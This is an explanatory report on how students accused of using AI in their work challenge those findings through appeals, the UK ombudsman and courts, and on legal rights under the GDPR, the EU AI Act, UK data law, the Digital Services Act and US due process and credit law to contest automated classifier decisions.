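A student who disputes a finding that she used AI usually replies first to the teacher who accused her, then appeals within the university. If that fails, she may be able to complain to an ombudsman or go to court. These outside bodies mostly look at whether the university treated her fairly and had enough evidence, rather than deciding who wrote the essay. She can therefore lose even if she wrote it herself, and a ruling in her favor does not necessarily mean that they found her innocent.

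### What each body decides

Students in England and Wales can complain to the ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), only after exhausting their university's own procedures, according to Times Higher Education's *Financial crisis drives student complaints to record high* (2026). American students have no equivalent national body, so their next step is usually a lawsuit.

| Who decides | Main question | Standard |
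|---|---|---|
| Misconduct panel | Did the student break the rules on AI? | More likely than not |
| Internal appeal | Does an error or new information justify changing the result? | Depends on the university |
| OIA | Did the university follow its procedures and reach a reasonable decision? | Reasonableness, with no review of academic judgment |
| New York court, private university | Did the university have a rational basis and substantially follow its own rules? | "Arbitrary and capricious" |
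| Minnesota Court of Appeals, state university | Did the university follow its rules, respect due process and have enough evidence? | "Substantial evidence" for the findings |
| Federal court, public university | Did officials violate the student's constitutional right to due process? | Notice and a fair hearing, and no conduct that "shocks the conscience" |

"Substantial evidence" requires only enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the finding, even if another reasonable person would reject it. Suppose a panel finds a student responsible because it thinks there is a 60% chance that she used AI. A judge who reads the same file might put the chance at 40%, but would still uphold the finding if a reasonable panel could have made it.

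The start of a case is a student's best chance to have someone examine who wrote the essay. The OIA's *Casework note* on AI and misconduct says that universities must prove the allegation and that the student does not have to disprove it. Universities should also give the student all the relevant evidence, including any detector report, in time to respond.

Universities don't always hear from students before penalising them. In Times Higher Education's *It is too easy to falsely accuse a student of using AI*, a lawyer describes a student called Emily who learned by email that her markers had given her a zero and that the university had recorded an offence. She had not had a chance to defend herself and did not know how to challenge the verdict.

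The ombudsperson at Toronto Metropolitan University reported that some instructors had penalized students without taking their suspicions to the academic integrity office (Randfield, 2026, *Increased academic misconduct cases attributed to AI use*). A student penalized this way may have no official finding to appeal.

Where a formal process exists, it can be slow. WBRZ's *Navigating AI, students flagged for misconduct wait for hearing* (2026) describes a first-year student at Louisiana State University whose essay about a personal experience scored 100% on Turnitin's detector in November 2025. She was still waiting for a decision in January, with no credit for the course and two scholarships at risk. The university received 1,488 misconduct cases of all kinds that fall, and almost half were still open.

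Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026) reviewed the procedures of 140 universities. It found that the universities increasingly relied on students' declarations, admissions and vivas (oral examinations about the submitted work), with fewer safeguards than students' unions might expect.

Internal appeals sometimes succeed. Wallace (2026) reported in October, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown had successfully appealed an F for allegedly submitting AI-generated work.

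### Newby v. Adelphi University

Orion Newby, the Adelphi student whose essay scored 100% on Turnitin's detector, has autism and had help with the essay from a tutor in a university support program. His professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, met him three days later and reported him the same day. In the report, Oelze accused him of using Grammarly, a writing assistant, as generative AI. According to Oelze, Newby said that AI had not fabricated the essay but that he had used Grammarly. In his court petition, Newby says he denied using Grammarly to write it.

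On December 3, 2024, Adelphi's academic integrity officer, Michael Lacombe, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible. Newby had to attend a plagiarism workshop within 30 days or face a hold on his registration.

Oelze emailed Newby the next day to say he had expected Lacombe's team to make its own decision, but the system seemed to treat Newby as responsible unless he contested the claim again. He encouraged Newby to do so. Newby appealed to Lacombe, who refused the appeal two days later and said a group of faculty had found Oelze's evidence sufficient.

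Newby sued in July 2025. On January 28, 2026, Justice Randy Sue Marber of the Supreme Court, Nassau County, annulled the finding and the refusal of the appeal for these reasons:

- Oelze's email, "at a minimum", undermined the accusation on which everything else rested, so the finding and the refusal had no rational basis.
- Adelphi's code of conduct gave students the right to an adviser of their choice, and Newby didn't get one. Adelphi argued that only its separate academic integrity code applied, but Marber held that the code of conduct applied too.
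- The code also promised a meaningful opportunity to be heard, and Lacombe did not consider the results from the two other detectors.
- Lacombe issued the original decision and also ruled on the appeal, which deprived Newby of a meaningful appeal.

Marber ordered Adelphi to erase the violation from Newby's record and canceled the sanction. She denied every request she had not specifically addressed, including his claim for tuition and fees.

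The judgment does not find that Turnitin's detector is unreliable, that the other two detectors were right, or that Newby wrote the essay. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* reported that the court "found that he did not use artificial intelligence", but Marber made no such finding.

The email is a weaker ground for challenge than the procedural ones, because Oelze did not write that he had changed his mind. He may only have wanted someone else to check his suspicion. Even then, the finding had a serious problem, because Oelze thought Lacombe's office would decide whether Newby was responsible, while Lacombe told Newby in the notice that Oelze had already decided.

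The ruling on the other detectors is also narrow, since it required Adelphi to consider their results but not to accept them. If Lacombe had explained why he trusted Turnitin more, Newby would have had a much weaker argument on this point. Steptoe, a law firm that advises universities, recommends letting students challenge a detector's reliability during the misconduct process.

After the ruling, Adelphi told CBS News that it was "evaluating" the decision. Dagens PS later reported that Newby was back at the university with a clean record and that his family had spent over $100,000 on the case. The report did not mention an appeal. Despite its name, New York's Supreme Court is a trial-level court, so other courts do not have to follow the judgment.

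### Yang v. University of Minnesota

Haishan Yang, a third-year PhD student in health economics at the University of Minnesota, took an eight-hour exam in August 2024 that allowed class materials but banned AI tools. The four faculty members who graded it suspected that he had used AI (Brown, 2026, *U of M expulsion over alleged AI cheating upheld on appeal*).

The law firm LCW's *Federal Court Upholds University's Disciplinary Process in AI Misconduct Case* (2025) summarizes the evidence against Yang. His answers seemed inconsistent with his earlier writing and contained ideas the class had not covered. The graders also compared them with ChatGPT's answers and found nearly identical examples and phrasing, including several exact matches.

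A match like this is weaker evidence if honest students' answers often match ChatGPT's too. A standard exam question might lead both ChatGPT and a student with the class notes to the same textbook phrase. Comparing the same ChatGPT answers with those of other students who took the exam could help show how often this happens. If only one student's answers match, coincidence is a much less plausible explanation.

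Yang submitted a 35-page defense and chose a formal hearing. An advocate represented him before a panel of five faculty members and students, and both sides presented evidence and questioned witnesses. The advocate tried to generate new ChatGPT outputs to challenge the university's comparison, but the chair, JaneAnne Murray, stopped the demonstration because the committee "does not create new evidence" during hearings.

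A reasonable argument for this rule is that ChatGPT's answers can vary from run to run, so a few outputs generated in the hearing room might be unrepresentative, and the other side would have no time to check them. But the university had also generated outputs for its case before the hearing. To respond with outputs of their own, a student needs to know in advance what the university typed into ChatGPT and what came back. Yang complained that he received a link to some of the AI-generated evidence only at the end of the hearing. According to Brown, the Minnesota Court of Appeals replied that he had received months of notice about the charges and the AI evidence.

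The panel voted 5–0 that Yang had used AI, and expelled him. A vice provost upheld the decision in January 2025, according to *Order of Dismissal* (McKenzie, 2025), a ruling that rejected Yang's separate complaint under Minnesota's data law. The expulsion also ended his student immigration status.

Accounts differ on how much the university relied on a detector. Minding the Campus' *UMN Expels Student for AI Use, Yet Faculty Practices Go Unchecked* (2025), an opinion piece, claims that the hearing "relied heavily on GPTZero". But Brown's account of the appeal says the panel did not rely on AI-detection evidence, although it admitted an AI-probability score over Yang's objection. The panel cited the graders' ability to recognize AI writing, irrelevant sources, missing citations, repeated excuses and inconsistent testimony.

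Brown's account is more credible because it describes what the court found after reviewing the record. The score may still have influenced a panel member or made the graders more confident.

Yang sued university employees in federal court in January 2025, seeking reinstatement and over $4 million. Two days later, Judge Jeffrey Bryan denied a preliminary injunction (PacerMonitor, *Yang v. University of Minnesota*, 2025). The court dismissed the case on October 31, 2025.

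Yang claimed that his expulsion violated substantive due process, which protects people from arbitrary government action however fair the procedure. To succeed on such a claim, a student has to show that officials acted in bad faith or departed substantially from accepted academic norms, and the court held that Yang had not shown this. He also claimed that the hearing was biased and unfair. The court found that he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full opportunity to present evidence, and an appeal. It added that this claim was premature because he had not exhausted his state-law remedies.

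LCW reports that the court dismissed the case "without prejudice", meaning Yang could refile it. Mealey's *Due Process Claim Dismissed In Expelled Student's AI Cheating Case* (2025) reports a dismissal "with prejudice", which is final, but only for the substantive due process claim. Both reports could be partly right. The judge may have dismissed the substantive claim permanently and left the procedural one open, since a court that considers a claim premature normally lets the plaintiff refile it later.

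The Minnesota Court of Appeals ruled against Yang in a separate case on February 2, 2026. It held that the university had followed its procedures, had not violated his due process rights and had substantial evidence for its findings, according to Minnesota Lawyer's *Court of Appeals Digest* (2026). Yang had objected to time limits, interruptions, limits on cross-examination and the AI-probability score, but the court did not think any of these broke the university's rules. The judges, like Marber in New York, reviewed the university's decision and did not investigate who wrote the answers.

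Steptoe notes that Newby's professor used a detector, while Yang's professor relied on her own comparison with his earlier work. The difference in procedure explains the results at least as well, since Yang had a hearing, an advocate and an appeal to someone outside the panel, and Newby had none of these.

### Complaints to the OIA

In July 2025, the OIA published six summaries of complaints involving AI, according to Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* (2025). Five of the complaints came from students whose universities had accused them of misusing AI. The OIA upheld two of these five in full and one in part, helped settle another, and rejected one.

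The autistic student whose earlier essay had also triggered the detector won in full. The OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* explains that the panel had examined the essay itself and had not relied only on the software, but had not properly considered the student's planning and preparation. The panel had also compared the essay with the student's other work without sharing all the evidence it used, so the student could not explain any differences.

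The OIA upheld another complaint, described in *AI and academic misconduct* (2025), from an international student whose university held a viva after Turnitin flagged some coursework. The university gave the work a zero because the student did not show a good understanding of it. The student replied that a lot of time had passed since submission. The OIA criticized the university for withholding its evidence until the viva and for asking only about the subject, not about how the student had done the work.

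A viva is a reasonable way to follow up a flag, but it tests memory as well as authorship. A student who wrote an essay in November may have forgotten much of it by a viva in March, while one who used a chatbot can study the essay the night before. In its casework note, the OIA advises universities to take the delay into account.

In the case of the student who had looked up synonyms on Google, the OIA could check the panel's account against a full transcript of the viva, which contained no admission of using AI to paraphrase. The university had also broken its promise to ask for notes, plans and earlier versions, and had not considered whether Turnitin might be less reliable for a non-native speaker. The complaint succeeded only in part, because another person had helped the student more than the proofreading rules allowed.

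One postgraduate's case was harder to defend because the essay contained apparently invented references as well as text that Turnitin had flagged. The student blamed poor record-keeping and provided the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The OIA was concerned that the university had not explained why this evidence failed to persuade it. The university then offered to reconsider the case, and the student accepted.

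The student whose complaint failed had admitted during a viva to using AI on a dissertation without declaring it. The OIA found that the university had considered a suitable range of evidence and imposed a proportionate penalty.

In the remaining summary, an MBA student complained that the feedback on a dissertation was too generic and cited a detector that had labeled some of the feedback AI-generated. The university replied that detectors did not give conclusive results and that the markers had used a template. The OIA accepted that it was reasonable to give more weight to the markers' account of how they had worked than to the detector's result. A student accused of using AI can make the same argument, particularly if she has drafts to support her account.

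### Other lawsuits

Arguing that AI detectors are unreliable may not be enough to overturn a finding of AI use, as a case in Dubai shows. A university dismissed a master's student in international dispute resolution law after an investigator concluded that he had used AI for parts of his thesis and copied material without acknowledgment. The student argued in court that detection software was unreliable, but a court-appointed expert found inaccurate or fabricated references in the thesis, including court rulings that did not exist. Ali reports in *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master’s programme* that on October 29, 2026, Dubai's Court of Cassation held that doubts about detectors did not invalidate this other evidence.

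This case is unusual because the courts considered the expert's new analysis of the disputed work, not only how the university had handled it. The expert's most damaging findings did not settle who wrote the thesis, though a student who invents a court ruling has committed misconduct whether or not a chatbot helped.

Lawsuits against Yale and the University of Michigan raise further objections, but the published accounts describe only the students' allegations. It is unclear whether either court has since ruled on them.

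Yale suspended an executive MBA student after GPTZero flagged a final exam, and he sued in February 2025. He claims that the university pressured him to confess, denied him proper notice, and discriminated against him as a non-native speaker of English (Crowell & Moring, *Ivy League Lawsuit Centers on Alleged Impermissible Use of AI in Academia*, 2025). His suit includes claims for breach of contract and violations of federal civil rights law.

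The Michigan student says her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder contribute to a formal, highly structured style that her instructor mistook for AI writing. GovTech's *Student Sues University of Michigan Over AI Misconduct Accusation* reports her claim that the instructor gave a chatbot her outline and his feedback, then used the similarity between its output and her essay as evidence against her. The college found her responsible in December 2025. She says her appeal then stalled while the sanctions remained in place, and that the same instructor would grade her resubmitted essays.

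If that is what happened, the comparison was much weaker than the one in Yang's case, where a grader used only the exam questions. When a student's essay follows her outline, a chatbot given that outline will probably make the same points in the same order, whoever wrote the essay. The instructor could have checked this by giving the chatbot an outline from a student he trusted and seeing whether the output was just as similar to that student's essay.

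### Which evidence helped

Drafts, notes and earlier versions are usually better evidence for a student than another detector's verdict, because they show how she produced the work. They helped in two of the OIA cases, where the universities had not properly considered them. The immediate result in both was a new look at the case rather than a finding of innocence. In Huang and Grote's terms, the evidence met a triggering standard, but someone still had to decide whether it met an overturn standard.

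A version history, the record of changes that many word processors keep, can be more convincing than a few saved drafts. A chatbot can produce a rough draft and a polished one in a minute, but faking hours of typing, deleting and rearranging takes more effort. A student can still fake a version history, for instance by retyping a chatbot's text.

Suppose panels hear the cases of 100 students who wrote their own essays and 100 who used AI. If 80 of the honest students and 10 of the AI users can produce a detailed version history, then 80 of the 90 students who produce one are honest. A history is strong evidence in a student's favor in this example, but a panel that convicted all 110 students without one would punish 20 innocent people. Honest students may lack a detailed history because they wrote on paper, worked offline or pasted a finished draft into a new file.

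A file's metadata, such as its recorded creation time, can also count against a student. The OIA advises universities that use metadata to explain what they think it shows and let the student respond. A short editing time might mean that the student pasted in an essay from a chatbot, or that she wrote the text in another program.

Detector results that contradicted Adelphi's finding helped Newby because the university ignored them. Such results are easy to obtain, though, and a student can try several detectors and submit only the favorable results. A panel should therefore ask which detectors the student tried, and the student should ask how many times the university ran its own.

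General criticism of detectors has tended to fail when the university has other evidence, as in the Dubai case. It is more useful when students can connect it to their own work. For example, the autistic student's earlier false flag was evidence of how the detector classified that student's writing, which is much closer to the question a panel has to answer than an average error rate is.

Fabricated references, admissions and inconsistent explanations were the most damaging evidence against students. Each can mislead, because a student may copy a reference wrongly, a panel may misunderstand an answer about synonyms, and a frightened person may tell a confused story. But a student can answer this evidence by producing the source or the transcript, whereas she cannot inspect the reasons for a detector score.

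### How typical these cases are

Reported disputes are a small and unrepresentative sample, because most misconduct cases involving AI never reach an ombudsman, a court or a newspaper. The University of Edinburgh alone recorded 245 proven cases in 2024–25, according to The Tab's *Huge surge in AI misconduct cases recorded at Edinburgh University* (2026), and the university warned that the count might be incomplete.

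Four of the OIA's six summaries (67%) describe cases that ended at least partly in the student's favor. Across all complaints the OIA closed in 2025, the figure was 20%, according to Advance HE's *Governance News Alert*. Both figures count settlements as well as complaints upheld in full or in part, following the definition in the OIA's *Operating Report 2025*. The OIA publishes summaries to illustrate lessons for universities, not to represent its caseload, so the difference does not show that students accused of using AI are especially likely to win.

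The OIA's annual report, in *Sharing learning from complaints*, describes a "small but growing number" of disputes over AI misconduct. The casework note suggests that students may be less likely to complain if they received a light penalty or a chance to learn the rules, so cases with severe penalties are probably overrepresented among complaints. In the United States, the cost of a lawyer keeps many students out of court, however strong their evidence is.

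Published outcomes can also be incomplete. The OIA learned from the autistic student that the university had eventually cleared them. Its summaries do not include the final outcomes for the three other students whose universities offered to reconsider their cases or received a recommendation to do so.

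## Legal rights to challenge automated decisions

A student who has lost her appeal may still have rights under general laws on data protection, artificial intelligence or fair procedure. Similar rights protect people whose loans, benefits or social media accounts depend on a classifier. Most of these laws entitle people to notice, an explanation or human review. None expressly entitles them to a stability test, although two rulings by the European Union's highest court give them some grounds for requesting such evidence.

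### When a score counts as a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organization may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. If the organization relies on a contract or consent, the person has the right to obtain human intervention, to express their point of view and to contest the decision. A law that authorizes automated decisions must contain its own safeguards.

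A university will usually reply that a professor or a panel, not the detector, decided the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) rejected a similar defense in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. The case concerned a woman who could not get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The CJEU held that producing a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score.

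The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refused a loan in almost every case where the score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that this factual finding turned the score into a decision. A professor who relies on a detector therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by signing the form herself, because whether it applies depends on how often she departs from the score.

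Suppose professors at one university give a zero to 97 of every 100 students whose essays the detector flags, and professors at another give a zero to 30. The first university is much like the banks, so a student there could argue that the flag was the decision. Professors at the second evidently use other information, so Article 22 probably does not apply.

Even the figure of 97 would be inconclusive, because the professors might have found invented references in most of those essays. It would be more useful to know what happened to flagged students against whom the university had no other evidence. An individual student is unlikely to have such figures, but a data protection authority can demand any information it needs for its work.

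Universities also differ from banks in a way that might help them. The CJEU worried that a narrow reading would leave a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain its score, and the bank generally couldn't, because it wouldn't know how the agency had calculated it. A university that hires a detector company often remains the "controller", the organization legally responsible for the data, and the company works on its instructions. The student can then direct all her requests to the university. This leaves less of a gap, so a court might be less willing to treat the flag as a decision.

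If Article 22 does apply, the university may have broken the law even if it offered an appeal. The CJEU described the article as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not the person invokes it, so the university would need one of the exceptions. It would struggle to argue that its contract with the student makes a detector necessary, since universities have long marked essays without one. Consent is also doubtful if a student who refuses can't submit her work.

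In the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU also held that a national law authorizing automated decisions must require appropriate statistical procedures and measures that minimize the risk of errors. A student could argue that a detector fails this standard if its verdict changes when someone corrects a typo. But that wording comes from a recital, part of the regulation's preamble, and does not give the student a right to make the university test the detector.

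A student in the EU also has a simpler right that does not depend on Article 22. Under Article 15, she can ask the university for a copy of the personal data it holds about her. The CJEU held in Nowak (2017) that exam answers and examiners' comments on them are personal data, so a detector's report on her essay very probably is too. She should therefore be able to get the score and the highlighted passages, subject to other people's rights. The university normally has one month to reply and can take two more if the request is complex. If it refuses, she can complain to the national data protection authority or go to court.

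### Explanations and trade secrets

When a decision falls under Article 22, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month. Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her credit automatically and found that she couldn't afford it. The information it later gave her included a score suggesting her credit was very good and a statement that it had given certain demographic data "equal weighting".

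An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that this was not an adequate explanation. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, although the company had told CK nothing more. CK sued again, and the second court asked the CJEU what the company had to disclose. The CJEU answered in February 2025, more than five years after the first ruling.

An expert appointed by the second court had recommended giving CK her data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. To let her check this information, the expert also wanted the company to provide a list of scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could have used the list to see whether the company treated similar people alike, so the list would have been closer to test evidence than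 to an explanation.

The CJEU held that the controller must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied, even if the system is complicated. The court did not adopt the expert's list. Handing over a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not use either to contest the decision.

The CJEU came closest to addressing stability when it suggested that it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. For a flagged essay, the data are the words. With the simple detector that averages word scores, a student would be told that changing the result would take eight replaced words for an essay scoring 0.51, or 80 for one scoring 0.60. She would learn her margin without running the detector.

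The university might not have to give this answer, though, because the CJEU offered it as only one way to comply. The remark also covers changes that should affect the result, not just those that shouldn't. A lender could comply by telling an applicant that it would have approved her if she earned €5,000 more. That tells her what could get her approved but is no evidence that the refusal was wrong.

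In a less noticed but possibly more useful part of the ruling, the CJEU held that CK's right to an explanation covered any difference between the profile the phone company relied on and the result Dun & Bradstreet had shown CK. Suppose a student's essay scored 84% in September and 12% after an October update. If Article 22 applies, she could reasonably ask the university to explain why the results differ. The ruling gives some support to Freiesleben and colleagues, who read the GDPR as entitling people to conflicting predictions. But CK's two results already existed, and the ruling does not oblige a controller to run the program again to find a conflict.

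Companies often refuse to explain their software because it is a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access when it would compromise such a secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow this. The controller must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. A detector company might therefore have to show a judge its threshold and version records, even if the student never sees them.

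### The EU AI Act

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to risk. Apart from outright bans, its heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that make a system high-risk. They include some systems for recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. The education entries cover systems intended to:

- decide on admission or assign people to institutions or courses
- evaluate learning outcomes
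- assess what level of education someone should receive
- monitor and detect prohibited behavior by students during tests.

Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the last entry covers a system only if it both monitors and detects, and is intended for use in a controlled setting, such as a written or oral exam. Checking homework or essays for plagiarism or improper collaboration falls outside the entry, because students usually do this work unsupervised and the check takes place after they submit it. The draft does not mention AI-text detectors, but the same reasoning applies to them.

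This distinction is odd given the consequences for students. A program that watches for suspicious eye movements in an exam is high-risk, while a detector that could get a student expelled over her thesis is not. The Commission has little choice, however, because the entry refers to tests.

A detector meant for essays typed in a supervised exam is a harder case. The draft includes checks that happen "asynchronously", which suggests that a detector run after the exam could count, but it also requires the system to be for use during the test. The European Commission would exempt a system that a human supervisor uses only to confirm an existing suspicion about a student. In its example, the program analyzes the student's keystrokes and mouse movements, which is hard to reconcile with another passage in the draft that excludes systems that profile students from the exemptions.

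Some detectors could fall under the other education entries. The entry on learning outcomes covers programs that propose grades counting toward a final result. A detector probably falls outside this entry because it doesn't measure what a student has learned, but a grading program that automatically lowered the marks of flagged essays would have a weaker case for being excluded. A detector designed to screen application essays might fall under the admissions entry, which the draft extends to systems that assist in admission decisions.

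Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that the developer's stated purpose, including what it promises in its instructions and sales materials, is generally the key criterion for classifying an AI system as high-risk. A student could therefore find useful evidence in the detector company's advertising. The European Commission published the draft guidelines on 19 May 2026. They are not binding, but Mondaq expects the authorities to use them as a benchmark. According to the Commission's accompanying web page, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the examples are not exhaustive and may change.

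Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Developers must state the accuracy levels in the instructions they give to customers. Article 15 is the closest the Act comes to a stability requirement, but it applies to the system as a whole. A system might keep 99% of its verdicts under small edits to the input, which would probably satisfy any regulator, but a person whose verdict was in the other 1% could not learn that from the figure.

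It is also unclear what Article 15 will require in practice. Developers can use official technical standards to show that they comply, but few are available. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared by then, covering quality management. The rest were still in development after the standards bodies had missed two deadlines.

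Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person who believes a decision has significantly harmed her can ask the organization that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a panel that gave real thought to a score would still have to explain how it used the score. But the person can't demand the system's error rate or a rerun, and Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already give her the same right.

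In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* explains that it postponed the main high-risk rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027. These include the rules on classification, Article 15, and the duty to inform people that such a system helped make a decision about them.

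The postponement does not mention Article 86. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* sets 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, with exceptions that do not include the chapter containing Article 86. A person refused a bank loan in autumn 2026 could therefore argue that she already has a right to an explanation, because Annex III lists her kind of case. The bank would reply that no system is legally high-risk until the classification rules apply. It probably has the better argument, because otherwise it would owe explanations about a category that does not yet have legal effect. She would have a stronger claim under the GDPR if the decision was automated enough.

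### Automated decisions in the UK

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. Organizations can now make significant automated decisions on any ordinary legal basis for using personal data, with tighter limits where the decision relies on sensitive data such as health records. As safeguards, they must tell the person about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

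These safeguards apply only if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. In judging whether a person's involvement was meaningful, an organization must consider how far it reached the decision by profiling. If a university had a professor click "confirm" on every flag, that would not count as meaningful involvement. A short hearing in which the panel asks only why the detector might have flagged the essay is more debatable, because the panel does listen to the student.

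The question in the SCHUFA case was how much influence the score had, whereas the British rules focus on what the human did. British courts may consider CJEU rulings made since Brexit but do not have to follow them, so a student at an English university can cite SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet only as persuasive authority.

She sends her request to the university, which generally has a month to respond. Since June 2026, organizations must also give people a way to complain about how they handle personal data, and must acknowledge complaints within 30 days. She can then go to the data protection regulator or court. As in the EU, she can ask for her own data, including a detector report, whether or not the decision was automated. The new articles do not mention testing, but a human reviewer who has to intervene meaningfully could well want to know whether the detector would flag the same essay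 again.

### Removed posts and suspended accounts

In the EU, people who lose a post or an account on an online platform have more detailed rights than most students do. The Digital Services Act covers decisions to remove or restrict content or suspend an account because the content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. It applies whether or not the decision was solely automated.

Under Article 17, the platform must give the user a statement of reasons that sets out the facts behind the decision, the rule the user broke, and the ways to challenge the decision. The statement must also disclose whether software detected the content and whether software made the decision. A user doesn't learn the classifier's score, threshold or version, so she can't tell whether her case was a close call.

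Article 20 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives users at least six months to complain to the platform free of charge. The platform must reverse its decision without undue delay if the user gives sufficient grounds. It can't rely on software alone to decide complaints, and qualified staff must supervise the outcome. Small companies are mostly exempt.

Article 21 then lets her take the dispute to an outside body that a national authority has certified. She pays nothing or a nominal fee, and the body should normally decide within 90 days, or 180 in very complex cases. Its decision does not bind the platform, which only has to engage in good faith, and either side can still go to court. The body can usually tell whether the post broke the rules by reading it. This makes the dispute much easier to settle than one over who wrote an essay, which reading the text rarely reveals.

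Platforms must publish how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed. The reversal rate among complaints does not measure the classifier's error rate. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, 50,000 (5%) of them wrongly. People whose posts broke the rules seldom complain, so suppose only 0.5% of them do, and that the platform reviews every complaint correctly. The reversal rate then depends on how many of the wrongly treated users complain.

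| Share of wrongly treated users who complain | Justified complaints | Unjustified complaints | Reversal rate | Actual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1,000 | 4,750 | 17% | 5% |
| 10% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 51% | 5% |
| 40% | 20,000 | 4,750 | 81% | 5% |

The classifier is the same in every row. If a platform made it easier to appeal, its reversal rate might rise sharply, and a critic could mistake this for a drop in accuracy. Dividing reversals by all removals instead would give an error rate of only 0.1% in the first row, which is far too low because most people whose content was wrongly removed didn't appeal.

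Real reviews can also be wrong. A platform may restore a post because arguing is not worth the effort, or uphold a removal because the reviewer glanced at the original flag. An outside body's reversal rate can be even more misleading, because the platform has already upheld those removals in its own review and the users who appeal them are unusually persistent. To estimate the error rate, reviewers would have to check a random sample of all removals, including undisputed ones, without knowing the classifier's verdict.

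The Act requires platforms' transparency reports to include indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation, and the largest platforms must break these down by official EU language. A user who posts in Maltese could use these figures to argue that the classifier works badly in her language. But the figures are averages, and no user has a right to see how her own post would score after a small edit.

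### Public universities and benefit offices in the United States

The United States has no general law on automated decisions comparable to Article 22. The strongest protection is the Constitution, which forbids government bodies from taking away a person's liberty or property without due process. This rule applies to public universities and benefit offices but not to private universities such as Adelphi, whose students must rely on state law or their contract with the university.

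In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court held that a public school must tell a student what it accuses her of before a short suspension. If she denies it, the school must explain its evidence and let her give her side. Longer suspensions and expulsions may require a more formal procedure. Courts demand much less when a school makes an academic judgment, as the Court held in *Board of Curators v. Horowitz* (1978). A student accused of using AI therefore has reason to stress that the university found her guilty of misconduct, while the university may prefer to say that it merely graded her essay.

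To decide how much procedure is due, courts use the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). They weigh the person's interest against the government's, including the cost of extra procedures. They also consider how likely the existing procedure is to produce a mistake, and how much an additional safeguard would help.

Evidence about stability helps answer this last question. Suppose a benefits office stops payments whenever a fraud score crosses a threshold, and a second run of the same program reverses 20% of its verdicts. When the two runs disagree, one must be wrong, so their average error rate is at least 10%. If a rerun costs a few cents, the office will struggle to argue that this safeguard is too expensive. But the claimant needs to know the reversal rate, and the Mathews test does not by itself entitle her to have it measured.

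Courts have been willing to examine the quality of a formula. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal court in Idaho held that the state had violated due process by setting disabled people's care budgets with a tool that produced arbitrary results. In a lawsuit by Houston teachers over secret performance scores, another federal court allowed their due process claim to go to trial, but the parties settled before any court decided it. In both cases, the system largely determined the outcome. If a panel has other evidence, as in Yang's case in Minnesota, a court may consider the score harmless.

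American students have another route to the detector report. The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act covers schools and universities that receive federal education funds, including most private universities. A student who is 18 or older, or who attends a university, can inspect her education records, and the institution has up to 45 days to comply. She can ask it to correct a record that is inaccurate or misleading, and gets a hearing if it refuses. She can't use this process to reopen a judgment about her grade, but her right to inspect records could help her obtain a score that the university withheld, if the university kept it.

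### Credit applications and state laws

American credit law is much more specific. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender must normally tell an applicant within 30 days whether it has approved or refused her application. After a refusal, it must give the main reasons or tell her that she has 60 days to ask for them. The lender can't simply say that she failed to reach the required score.

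If a lender relied on a credit bureau's report in refusing credit, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and disclose the score it used and the main factors that lowered the score. The applicant has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and can dispute errors, which the bureau generally has to investigate within 30 days.

These rights work well for someone like Huang and Grote's Aisha, whose bank had outdated records of her debts. They do much less for an applicant whose data are correct but whose score fell a point short because of which model the lender happened to train. The listed reasons would correctly explain that model's decision, but another equally accurate model might have approved her for reasons that were just as true.

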